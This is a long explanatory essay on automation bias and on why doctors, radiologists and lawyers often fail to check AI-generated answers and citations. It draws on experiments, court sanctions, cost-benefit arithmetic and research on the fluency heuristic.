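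In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the physicians' average was 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other. They also rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint of the scale.

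The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated the drug 67.6 for patients with the high-sensitivity label and 47.2 for the rest.

The physicians' own decisions partly explain this. A physician in the first experiment who treated 89% of the 30 highly sensitive patients left only about three untreated, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. But physicians could have discovered that the labels were wrong by comparing only the patients they treated, and an average physician in that experiment treated about 27 with one label and 17 with the other. The evidence was on the screen, but they didn't make the comparison, and a log of what they had opened would not have revealed this.

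Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody had told these doctors that the system was experimental. This is a fair defence of their choice of whom to treat, but a weaker one of their effectiveness ratings, which depended on results they had just seen.

The invented disease is a bigger limitation for understanding experts in their own field. The researchers chose it so that prior knowledge would not interfere, which meant the physicians could not use their expertise. The experiments tested how doctors learn from feedback about a disease they know nothing about. All of the physicians also saw labels attributed to an AI, so it is unclear whether they would have trusted a human colleague's labels any less.

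### Experts compared with novices

Vinas and her co-workers had earlier found the same pattern in anonymous internet users. This suggests that a medical degree gives little protection in such a task, but the two groups were tested in separate experiments, and only the newer ones explicitly presented the labels as the work of an AI. Direct comparisons come from two radiology studies, in which researchers gave the same images and the same wrong advice to readers with different amounts of experience. Neither study involved a chatbot.

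The larger effects come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assigned each to a standard category for how suspicious it looked. For each image, they saw a category they believed an AI had suggested. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build confidence in the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

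| Experience of reader | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were good. With bad suggestions, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers, but they still got more than half of the images wrong.

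Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, found a sharper contrast. Nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan once with software that marked suspected aneurysms and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless.

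The inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgments of these harmless spots without the software, but in only seven with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, a change that could easily be chance, and the very experienced readers stayed at 19. Three readers per group are too few to conclude that specialists are unaffected, especially given the mammogram results. The tasks also differed. The false alarms were normal features such as loops in a blood vessel, which a specialist learns to recognise, whereas the category of a mammogram is a matter of degree, so readers may be more easily influenced.

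The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the very experienced readers went from 94% to 97%. A hospital that withheld the software from its junior staff to protect them from false alarms would miss more aneurysms.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by the AI even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. A researcher who counted only follow-up scans would wrongly conclude that they had believed the AI.

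All three groups read faster with the software. The very experienced readers cut their average time per scan from 153 to 118 seconds and were still no more likely to accept a false alarm. Because they spent less time on each scan, closer inspection can't easily explain this, so they were probably relying on recognition. Someone who has seen enough aneurysms and blood vessel loops can tell them apart by sight. Recognition is much less useful for catching a made-up page number, as the NASA scientists found with citations to their own papers.

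## Time, rare errors and the decision to check

When experts can't recognise whether an answer is right, they have to open the source, which takes time. They may skip this check because it isn't worth the time. This is the most charitable explanation of their behaviour, and it is precise enough to test.

### When a check pays

Whether to check a claim depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the claim is wrong, the chance *d* that a check would find the error, the loss *L* if the error gets through, and the cost *c* of the check. A reader who skips the check loses *p* × *L* on average. A reader who checks pays *c*, and still suffers the loss when the claim is wrong and the check misses it, which costs *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average. Checking is the cheaper choice when

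*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has drafted a brief with 30 citations for a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour. Each citation takes her five minutes to look up, so one check costs $25, and all 30 take 150 minutes and cost $750. Each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and a check finds 95% of errors. The chance that at least one citation is wrong is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If she checks them all, the chance that a wrong one remains drops to about 3%.

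On average, she has to check 52.6 citations to catch one error, at a cost of about $1,316. Checking is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation would cost her more than that.

Now suppose she believes that the error rate is 0.2%. She would expect to need ten times as many checks to catch an error, so the loss that justifies checking rises tenfold, to about $13,158. If a wrong citation would really cost her $10,000, each $25 check prevents an average loss of $190, but she thinks it prevents only $19. She skips all 30 and saves $750. The checks would have prevented an average of $5,700 in losses. (This assumes that two wrong citations cost twice as much as one. If a judge would impose the same fine for any number of them, checking all 30 pays once the fine exceeds about $1,765.)

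*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) develops a similar model in which a person also chooses how long to check. As checking continues, the chance of having found an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to clean up if it is missed. With these figures, checking saves time on average if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

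Under those assumptions, a worker who knows the true error rate should spend about 12 minutes checking each draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, and about four minutes if 2% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better chatbot saves this worker time without making the finished work more accurate, until it becomes so good that checking no longer pays. (The result depends on a search that could always go on longer. A lawyer who has looked up every citation has nothing left to search.)

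Lijo also calculates that overestimating the error rate wastes less time than underestimating it. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about seven minutes.

To test the model, Lijo had an AI system check financial briefs, with instructions that put a price on each lookup and each missed error. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. When it was given the true rate, it missed none. The result illustrates how much damage a wrong value of *p* can do when the rest of the reasoning is sound, though it is not evidence about lawyers, since the system was following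 the arithmetic in its instructions.

### Cheap checks and spot checks

The five-minute check in the example combines tasks that take very different amounts of effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of workers who choose how hard to verify AI output, assumes that the first checks catch obvious errors and that catching deeper ones takes much more work, such as redoing a calculation or consulting a specialist. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated firms, estimates that checking whether a cited passage exists takes almost no effort.

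Suppose the lawyer needs 30 seconds to check whether a case exists, at a cost of $2.50. Even if she believes that only 0.2% of citations are fabricated, the check is worth making once a fabrication would cost her more than about $1,316. Making a check ten times cheaper offsets a belief that errors are ten times rarer. Some interface changes aim to reduce the cost of checking in this way.

Deeper checks can easily use up the time a chatbot saves, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out. If the lawyer's chatbot saved her two hours of drafting, two and a half hours of checking would leave her half an hour worse off. *The Checking Problem* concludes that a tool is worth using with full review only where checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. Copying figures from a form meets that condition, but work that is mostly judgement often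 doesn't.

A busy expert might check only a sample, but this works badly when errors are rare. If one of the lawyer's 30 citations is wrong and she checks five at random, she has a one in six chance of finding the error. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) generalises the problem. Suppose a reader thinks a document is equally likely to be clean or to contain two false claims. To be 80% sure it is clean, she must check five claims if the document has ten, or 40 if it has 80, and find them all correct. To be 90% sure, she must check seven or 53. A chatbot can lengthen a report in seconds, but the reader must then check more claims before she can trust it.

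She can improve on checking a random sample by choosing citations she has never heard of, or those the argument depends on. But a fabricated citation may look familiar, as the fourth reference in the kidney specialist's summary did.

### Learning from mostly correct answers

The lawyer doesn't know the true error rate, so she has to estimate it from experience. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, the chance that 50 answers are all correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. So even if users checked every one of their first 50 answers, more than a third would find no errors.

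Users who check fewer answers see even fewer errors. If she checks one answer in five, she checks ten of the 50, and there is an 82% chance that all ten are correct. The 40 unchecked answers also look like successes unless an error causes her trouble later. Her estimate of *p* falls, she checks less, and she has fewer chances to find out that she was wrong. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, says in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that such users "don't ever get to the ground truth."

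An expert who has checked fifty of a chatbot's answers and found no errors can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 5.8%. By the same rule, which Lijo recommends for deciding when to stop checking, she would need about 150 correct answers in a row to show that the rate is below 2%, and about 1,500 to show that it is below 0.2%. Few people have checked 1,500 answers from one chatbot, and the company would probably replace the model before they finished.

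Past answers are also a useful guide only to questions of the same kind. Fifty correct answers about common drugs are little evidence that a chatbot will be right about dosing in dialysis patients. Specialists may be especially likely to overlook this difference, because they ask chatbots both everyday questions and obscure ones in their own field, where errors may well be more frequent. If they judged the chatbot by its average accuracy across both, they would overestimate its reliability on the questions that matter most.

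This account of learning is based on arithmetic and Nightingale's remark, not on an experiment that followed users over time. There is also some evidence that people can follow bad advice even when their estimate of *p* isn't low. The students in Skitka's study overestimated their automated aid's error rate threefold and still followed most of its wrong recommendations.

Axios raises the worry that people will stop checking altogether if AI becomes accurate enough. Not checking would be reasonable for many questions, such as film trivia. But a reader who stops checking trivia because chatbots have improved may also stop checking drug doses, where an error would be as harmful as ever.

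### Rare errors are easier to miss

The rarity of errors can also reduce *d*, the chance that a check succeeds. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who search images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

If the same applies to checking text, an expert's checks will become less reliable as chatbots improve. In the lawyer's case, a fall in *d* from 95% to 70% would raise the loss that justifies a check from $1,316 to about $1,786, a modest change compared with the tenfold rise caused by a mistaken belief about *p*. More seriously, she would do all the work of checking and still miss 30% of the errors.

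The effect probably carries over from images to some checks more than others. A lawyer who searches a database for a fictitious case will find nothing, and noticing that takes little vigilance. Comparing the twentieth quotation with its source is much more like searching an image, because she has to spot one altered word among many correct ones.

The effect is also a reason to think that experiments with planted errors overestimate how well people catch mistakes. To get usable results, researchers plant far more errors than a good chatbot would make. In the Pakistani trial, half of the cases in the flawed-advice group contained an error, and in *DeepFact* about a fifth of the claims did. Participants might well have missed a larger share of the errors if only one case or claim in fifty had been wrong.

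### Do people check more when they have more time?

Participants in experiments often say they didn't check answers because they lacked time. In a study described in *PaperTrail* (2026), participants had around 20 minutes for tasks using a tool that answers questions about scholarly papers. Over half named time constraints as a barrier to using the tool's source features properly. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Scientific American reports that some participants in a Boston University experiment on ChatGPT also said the time limit had made them verify its answers less often. These explanations may be accurate, but participants may also find it more comfortable to blame a time limit than themselves.

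Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied the time limit and logged which sources people opened. The 393 people in the final sample, all recruited online, played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a dispute over polluted water. They had seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending their decision. Some had ten minutes, which felt rushed in pilot tests, and others had 30, which did not. The researchers also varied access to a chatbot that could answer questions about the documents. People had it throughout the session, only for the first third, only for the last third, or not at all.

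People who started without the chatbot opened many more documents while writing when they had 30 minutes instead of ten, but people who had it from the start opened only slightly more. With 30 minutes, those without a chatbot opened an average of 3.63 documents while writing, compared with 2.42 for those who had one throughout.

The essay scores showed a similar pattern. The extra 20 minutes raised the average score from 2.75 to 5.76 points for people without a chatbot, and from 3.49 to 4.71 for those who had one throughout. The chatbot seemed to raise scores when people had less time and lower them when people had more, although neither difference between the groups was statistically significant on its own.

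Opening a document is not quite the same as checking a chatbot's answer against it. Zhi and colleagues found no case in testing where their chatbot misrepresented a document, so participants had few such errors to catch. But participants who had plenty of time and a chatbot from the start most often described using the chatbot to confirm facts and clear up uncertainties, though they also had time to consult the documents.

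### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested a much tighter limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In the second of their three experiments, 485 people worked on seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. They did one puzzle, at a random point in the sequence, without help. For the other six, they could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. A computer assigned 228 people to the 30-second limit and let the other 257 take as long as they liked.

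| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when they could | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its advice when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its advice when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The last two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but it did not make them consult the chatbot more or follow its wrong advice more often. If anything, they followed good advice less often, perhaps because some ran out of time.

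Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of all three experiments gives a different impression. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, time pressure multiplied by 3.19 the odds that they followed its advice rather than rejecting it and answering correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

Much of this shift came from people who rejected the wrong advice but still got the puzzle wrong. Under time pressure, the share who rejected the advice and answered correctly fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, while the share who rejected it and answered incorrectly rose by about eight points, to 13.8%. Hurried people were therefore less able to replace a bad answer with a good one. The evidence that they deferred to the chatbot more is much weaker.

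The group without a time limit is at least as informative about whether people skip checks because checking takes time and effort. These people could work through each puzzle for as long as they wanted, and they still followed wrong advice about three-quarters of the time. Checking still took effort, and little depended on the answer. In another of the experiments, rewards for correct answers, combined with immediate feedback, made people reject more of the wrong advice. But if a deadline were the main reason people skip checks, removing it should have helped more.

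Participants did not have to be experts, and the researchers told online participants not to use outside aids. The experiment therefore measured whether people worked out an answer themselves, not whether they looked one up. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) outlines a more relevant test. It would vary the time pressure on people doing a literature review that contains fabricated citations, and use system logs to record who checks the citations. The abstract gives the design but no results.

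### The Indiana lawyer's three-day deadline

An Indiana case shows how hard it is to judge a claim that there was no time to check. On 28 July 2025, the defendants in an employment discrimination suit asked a federal court to order the plaintiff to hand over evidence. The plaintiff's lawyer had three days to respond. He filed his brief at 11 p.m. on the last day, and it cited two cases that did not exist. He later told the court that the short deadline was the main reason for the errors. Because he was busy, he had asked his paralegal, a formerly licensed attorney, to draft the brief, and he had not had time to review it carefully.

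In *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana did not accept this. The parties had discussed the dispute with the court on 9 July, more than three weeks before the brief was due, so the lawyer should already have done his research. He also subscribed to the legal database LEXIS, where he could have checked the citations in "only a few minutes". The court had less time to rule on the motion than he had to write the brief, and it still found that a case was missing.

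The magistrate judge recommended a $7,500 fine and referred the lawyer to the chief judge for possible discipline. In May 2026, a district judge fined the lawyer $2,000 instead, citing recent guidance from the appeals court, according to Law360's *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center et al*.

If "a few minutes" means five, checking the whole brief would have cost $25 at the rate in the earlier example. With *d* still at 95% and the $2,000 fine as the only loss counted, the check would have been worth the money if the chance that the brief contained a false citation was above 1.3%. Counting discipline or lost clients would lower that threshold. The lawyer's deadline could explain why he didn't read every cited case in full, but it doesn't explain well why he didn't look them up, since he filed with an hour of the due date left.

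The lawyer may, however, have believed that the chance was below 1.3%. His paralegal, who had legal training, had written the brief, and lawyers don't expect a colleague to invent cases. He told the court that she had used Fastcase, a legal research product, and no generative AI. The magistrate judge considered AI the "most logical explanation" for the citations but did not need to settle the question, because the lawyer was responsible for them either way. If he trusted his paralegal, he underestimated *p*, and a longer deadline might not have helped.

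Other lawyers have offered similar excuses. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* quotes a filing about a South Carolina lawyer who failed to verify his sources "out of haste and a naïve understanding of the technology". Lawyers in Michigan told a court that their internet connection failed while they were preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline, and that they had lapsed in following their standard verification process.

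The Michigan account fits the cost explanation best. Just before a midnight deadline, five minutes are worth far more than $25, because a late filing can harm the client's case. But all these lawyers were explaining themselves to judges who could punish them, so they had reason to cite a deadline rather than admit indifference. 404 Media found that the lawyers most often blamed their assistants.

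### Checks that take seconds

The cost formula explains many skipped checks. Experts have good reason to skip a slow check when they are overloaded or when an error would do little harm. Chatbot users in the qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) similarly said that an answer's importance and the perceived risk of error both influenced whether they verified it.

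The time a check takes and the rarity of errors don't explain well why people skip checks that take seconds and guard against large losses. Suppose a fabricated case would cost a lawyer $50,000 in fines and lost business, and that looking up a case takes 30 seconds, or $2.50 of her time. She should look up every citation unless she believes that fewer than one in 20,000 is fabricated. After years of publicity about fake citations, it is hard to imagine a lawyer who believes that.

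A defender of the formula could reply that *L* is smaller than it looks, because the lawyer suffers the loss only if someone notices. If she thinks courts catch one fabricated citation in a hundred, her expected loss from a fabricated citation falls from $50,000 to $500, and skipping the check makes sense if she believes fewer than about one citation in 190 is fabricated. The reply is fair and probably explains some carelessness in documents that no hostile reader will see, although the client or patient who bears the rest of the loss would calculate differently.

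But a defender with enough freedom to adjust *p* and *L* can make any skipped check look rational. The explanation is informative only if researchers measure people's beliefs about the error rate and the stakes before observing whether they check, and the studies of time pressure did not do this.

Repeat offenders are harder to explain in terms of costs and benefits. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had already learned that one of his filings cited a made-up precedent. According to Scientific American, he promised that it would not happen again, and then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", as one justice put it. He knew by then that his citations could be false and that people were looking at them. If he had been weighing costs and benefits, he would have sharply raised his estimates of both *p* and *L* and spent a minute checking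 the next citation.

The formula describes people who consider whether to check, which many may never do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, only 3% of participants explicitly justified not verifying an answer, and the reasons quoted have nothing to do with time. One participant "thought ChatGPT was reputable", and another trusted that the information came from valid Google sources. The low percentage is what one would expect if most skipped checks involve no decision, but it is weak evidence, since some of the other participants may have verified everything or not mentioned it. Someone who reads a confident, well-written paragraph and finds nothing wrong with it has no obvious reason to estimate error rates.

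## How fluent and confident text lowers scrutiny

Fluency is the ease with which a person reads and understands a text. Psychologists have found that people tend to take it as a sign of truth, a habit called the fluency heuristic. Text that is easy to process feels familiar, and a familiar claim seems more likely to be true. If the same habit applies to chatbot answers, an expert reading a well-written wrong answer may never feel the doubt that would lead her to check a source.

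### Repeated statements and coloured text

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with repeated statements. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked people to rate the truth of trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared each time and others were new. People became more likely to consider the repeated ones true. The usual explanation for this "illusory truth effect" is that people process a repeated statement more easily and mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

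Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for bias from small studies, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). This is roughly equivalent to a repeated statement getting a higher rating than a comparable new one 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

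Repetition makes a statement easier to read, but people may also remember the statement and assume they first saw it somewhere reliable. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz avoided this problem in 1999 by changing only the colour of the text. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements that placed a city in a country. They judged more statements true when the text was blue or red, which stood out on the white screen, than when it was green, yellow or light blue. The effect was only 0.13 standard deviations, or about 54% on the same rough scale.

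Estimates of how much easy-to-read text increases belief may be too high. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two new experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. When they combined their results with earlier studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

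*Judging fast and slow* (2021) cites studies in which people rated concrete statements as truer than abstract ones, and rhyming statements as truer than non-rhyming ones. It also found that time pressure does not strengthen the illusory truth effect, so a hurried expert is not necessarily more susceptible to fluent text than a relaxed one.

The classic experiments tested fluency in a narrow sense, such as how easily people could read a blue sentence on a white screen. A chatbot's answer is also grammatical and well organised, and it uses the vocabulary of the reader's profession. The experiments did not vary these qualities, so they make it plausible that polish lowers scrutiny but do not show by how much.

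### Why polish misleads in chatbot answers

People may rely on fluency because, as *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes, they learn from experience that fluent statements tend to be true. In one of its experiments, a learning phase paired fluency with falsehood, and people then judged fluent statements less likely to be true than less fluent ones. In another, people who had learned this reversed link from coloured text also applied it to repeated statements. The habit can therefore change with feedback, but an expert who rarely checks a chatbot's answers gets very little of it.

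Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, explain in economic terms why fluency fails as a cue with language models. Articulate prose used to take education and editing, so it was a sign of competence, though an imperfect one. Language models let people produce it with almost no effort, whether or not the content is true.

Suppose half the memos that reach a law firm partner are careful and half are careless. If 80% of the careful memos are polished and only 20% of the careless ones are, a polished memo has an 80% chance of being careful. Then everyone starts drafting with a chatbot and every memo is polished. A polished memo now has only a 50% chance of being careful, but a partner who hasn't adjusted will still read it as if the chance were 80%.

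In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee noted that they did exceptionally well on style and language, and GPT-4.1 wrote text nearly indistinguishable from a professionally drafted legal document. But the models also made frequent and serious citation errors, such as citing statutes that do not exist.

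The kidney specialist's fourth reference can illustrate how this works. Suppose it read as follows, with the name of a leading kidney journal after the title (the reference is invented):

> Hartmann L, Okoye C, Lindqvist P. Post-dialysis cefazolin dosing in high-flux haemodialysis: a randomised trial. 2019;34:1122–1130.

The authors' names are in the usual medical format. Cefazolin is a real antibiotic that doctors give to dialysis patients, often after a session. The title names the study design, as titles of trials usually do, and nine pages is a normal length for a report. The specialist also knows that the journal publishes trials like this one. A model trained on many genuine references can reproduce all of these features even when the paper doesn't exist.

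She could reread the reference and find nothing wrong. But if she searched PubMed for the title, she would not find the paper, though a real trial in a leading kidney journal would certainly be listed there. The details that make the reference convincing also make it easy to expose, while a vague phrase such as "studies suggest" would leave her with nothing to search for.

### Experiments on AI-written text

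Zhang and colleagues tested whether readers can tell polished fabrications from the truth. They recruited 81 people online and asked each to rate three short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The fabricated summaries matched the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. One credited the invention of silk to a fictional "Hua Dynasty". When the summaries carried no label or other signal, the fabricated ones averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant explained that the texts "sound believable and well written".

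Zhang and colleagues interpret this as readers substituting fluency for truth. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because all the summaries were equally polished. The researchers also excluded anyone who reported expert knowledge of the topics, and the remaining laypeople would have struggled just as much if they had ignored style altogether. The comparison also mixes topics, since without a signal the true summary was always about quantum computing, while the fabricated ones were about silk or matcha tea.

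A better test would change the wording but keep the content the same. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) comes closer to this, passing scientific texts along a chain of AI models. Readers found the version at step 101 more credible than the original, whether the original was hedged or assertive. They also found its level of confidence more appropriate, and for the hedged text that rating rose from 3.72 to 4.74. However, they became no more willing to use artificial sweeteners, the one behaviour they were asked about. The content may also have changed along the chain, so the wording may not fully explain the higher ratings.

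Readers don't always trust text that they find clear. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people rated research abstracts as clearer and more comprehensive when they believed that a language model had written them, but their trust did not differ significantly. (The belief may not have caused the ratings, since people could have guessed that an abstract was AI-written because it was so clear.)

### A warm chatbot and the decision to check

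Yazan and colleagues controlled the content more tightly in their experiment on warmth, which also recorded whether people checked the answers. They generated neutral answers to the six factual questions, then had the warm chatbot rewrite them. The warm versions opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. They were also a little longer, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of warmth and length.

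Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The increase for right answers was almost the same size and only just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), so warmth may well make people more likely to agree whether or not the chatbot is right. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the increase for wrong answers because it was the only one of the two that was significant.

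Participants seemed largely unaware that the chatbot's warmth influenced them. Only seven of the 199 mentioned it when explaining how they decided whether to trust the answers, and four of those seven held it against the chatbot.

Of the factors the researchers measured, trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of not checking. Participants whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary website, compared with otherwise similar participants with average trust. However, participants reported their trust in a questionnaire after the task. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in two mistakes would probably report less trust in chatbots, so part of the relationship may exist because checking lowered trust.

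Trust also left most of the variation between people unexplained. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened an ordinary website for every question and 63 never opened one. Because these 145 people did the same thing every time, the wording of a particular answer can hardly have affected whether they opened a website.

Many participants said they had checked when an answer sounded wrong, but they were about as likely to open an ordinary website when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The fluency account would predict this, because the researchers had given the right and wrong answers a similar structure and included links in both.

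People may not check a chatbot's answers more often when it sounds unsure. According to Yazan and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and co-workers found that an AI's expressions of uncertainty did not prompt people answering medical questions to seek more information. The experiment relied on people's own reports of whether they had searched, which are less reliable than a browser log.

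### Does knowledge override fluency?

One objection is that fluency matters only when people don't know the answer. Someone who has never heard of a city can judge a claim about it by little except how easily it reads, whereas a cardiologist reading about heart drugs can draw on what she knows. If so, experiments with trivia would exaggerate the danger to experts.

Fazio and colleagues challenged this view in 2015. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, repetition made people more likely to believe false statements even when a later test showed that they knew the correct answer. They then compared two models of how people judge a statement. In the knowledge-first model, a person searches her memory and relies on fluency only if she finds nothing relevant. In the fluency-first model, she accepts a statement immediately if it feels fluent and searches her memory only if it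 doesn't.

Let *K* be the chance that she retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the chance that fluency makes her say "true", and *G* the chance that she says "true" when she has to guess. The probability that she accepts a false statement is then

Knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

Fluency first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

Suppose an expert retrieves the relevant knowledge 90% of the time, half of her guesses are "true", and better writing raises *F* from 20% to 30%. The share of false statements she accepts then rises from 6% to 6.5% in the knowledge-first model and from 24% to 33.5% in the fluency-first model. Better writing therefore makes experts much more likely to accept false statements only if fluency comes first.

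The 2015 data supported the fluency-first model, but later work has weakened that conclusion. In part of the original research, a falsehood counted as "known" if 60% of a separate group had answered the question correctly, so many participants may not have known the answer. When psychologists reanalysed seven data sets with a revised knowledge-first model, neither model was clearly better.

They then ran two experiments to tell the models apart. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and highly implausible ones. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones. Only the knowledge-first model fitted these results. In the second, 126 students saw either a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. Helpful hints made them much more accurate but did not shrink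 the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the other, though its predictions were noticeably off.

The objection therefore seems partly right. Knowledge probably takes priority when people can retrieve it, and repetition has less effect on claims they can easily recognise as false. But repetition still had a small effect on the implausible falsehoods, and a chatbot's mistakes about dosing or case law are usually more plausible than those.

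Knowledge also offers little protection against fabricated references, even if it comes first. The kidney specialist may know the right dose of cefazolin, but she can't have memorised every paper in her field, so she can't tell from memory that the fourth reference doesn't exist. *K* is therefore close to zero for that claim, and both formulas reduce to *F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*. In the example above, she would accept 60% to 65% of false references under either model.

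Feeling knowledgeable about a topic can make people more likely to accept wrong answers about it. In the warmth experiment, participants who rated themselves one standard deviation more familiar with a topic had about 50% higher odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. These participants were members of the public, however, and specialists may judge their own knowledge more accurately.

### What has been tested on experts

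Almost none of this research involved experts reading about their own field. Most studies of the illusory truth effect tested convenience samples on trivia. The NASA scientists who overlooked false details in citations to their own papers were experts, but nobody tested them on a clumsily written version for comparison.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) tested wording on experts, using statements of scientific findings rather than chatbot conversations. Generics are broad present-tense claims, such as "exercise reduces anxiety" instead of the more cautious "exercise reduced anxiety in the people studied". Psychologists and biomedical researchers found generics less credible than laypeople did, but other scientists and other experts did not differ from laypeople. Expertise in general doesn't seem to make people wary of sweeping language, although training in some fields may. The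 study measured credibility, so it is unclear whether the psychologists and biomedical researchers would have checked the claims.

In *Eclipsing Expertise*, Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026) propose an experiment that would vary the fluency of an AI system's advice to professionals while keeping the analysis the same, including a planted logical error. They suspect that eloquent advice creates an illusion of sound reasoning and discourages experts from analysing it. The published abstract lists expected contributions but no results.

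The experiment could also have the opposite result. Clear writing can make an argument easier to follow, so readers may notice a flaw they might miss in a clumsy version.

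## Using one's own knowledge in place of a check

An expert can compare a chatbot's answer with what she already knows about her field, which a layperson cannot do. She does this as she reads, so it takes no extra time, and it often works. A cardiologist doesn't need a textbook to reject a dose that is ten times too high. But she is still only judging whether the answer is plausible, and even a specialist remembers far more about how her field works than about what a particular paper reported.

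### What reading catches and what it misses

Suppose the chatbot's summary for the kidney specialist had included this passage (the studies and the quotation are invented):

> The liver clears most cefazolin, so dialysis removes little of it from the blood. In a trial of 214 patients, Moreau and Singh (2017) found that a dose after each session kept drug levels adequate in 91% of them. They called the regimen "simple, safe and ready for routine use". A review by Adeyemi (2021) reached the same conclusion.

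A kidney specialist would probably stop at the first sentence because it contradicts a principle she uses in her daily work. The kidneys clear most cefazolin and dialysis removes much of it, so doctors often give the drug after a session.

Suppose that Moreau and Singh's trial exists but reported 71%, that they never wrote the quoted words, and that there is no review by Adeyemi. Nothing the expert knows would reveal these errors. Either percentage is believable, researchers often write sentences like the quoted one, and a review of the subject would not surprise her. She would have noticed if the passage had said 9%, so her knowledge limits how large an error she could miss. But the difference between 91% and 71% is one patient in five, and she can find that error only by reading the trial report.

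The NASA scientists had the same blind spot for false citation details, even with papers they had written.

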